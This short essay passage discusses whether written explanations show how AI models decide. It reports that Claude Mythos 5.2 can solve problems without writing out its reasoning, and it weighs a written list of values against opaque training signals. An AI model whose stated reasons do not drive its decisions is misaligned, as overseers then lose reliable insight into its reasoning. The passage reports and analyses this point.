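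A model can also learn to write good reasons without basing its decisions on them. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes a written explanation weaker evidence of how it reached an answer.

A text and thousands of unexplained clicks both leave uncertainty, but a developer can still reasonably prefer the text, because people can read it, find its ambiguities and revise it. For example, one of the 66 values is "being honest and considerate toward third parties, including vulnerable people". Under this definition, the model should be both honest and considerate towards the daughter's father, who is a vulnerable third party, so it has to decide which matters more.
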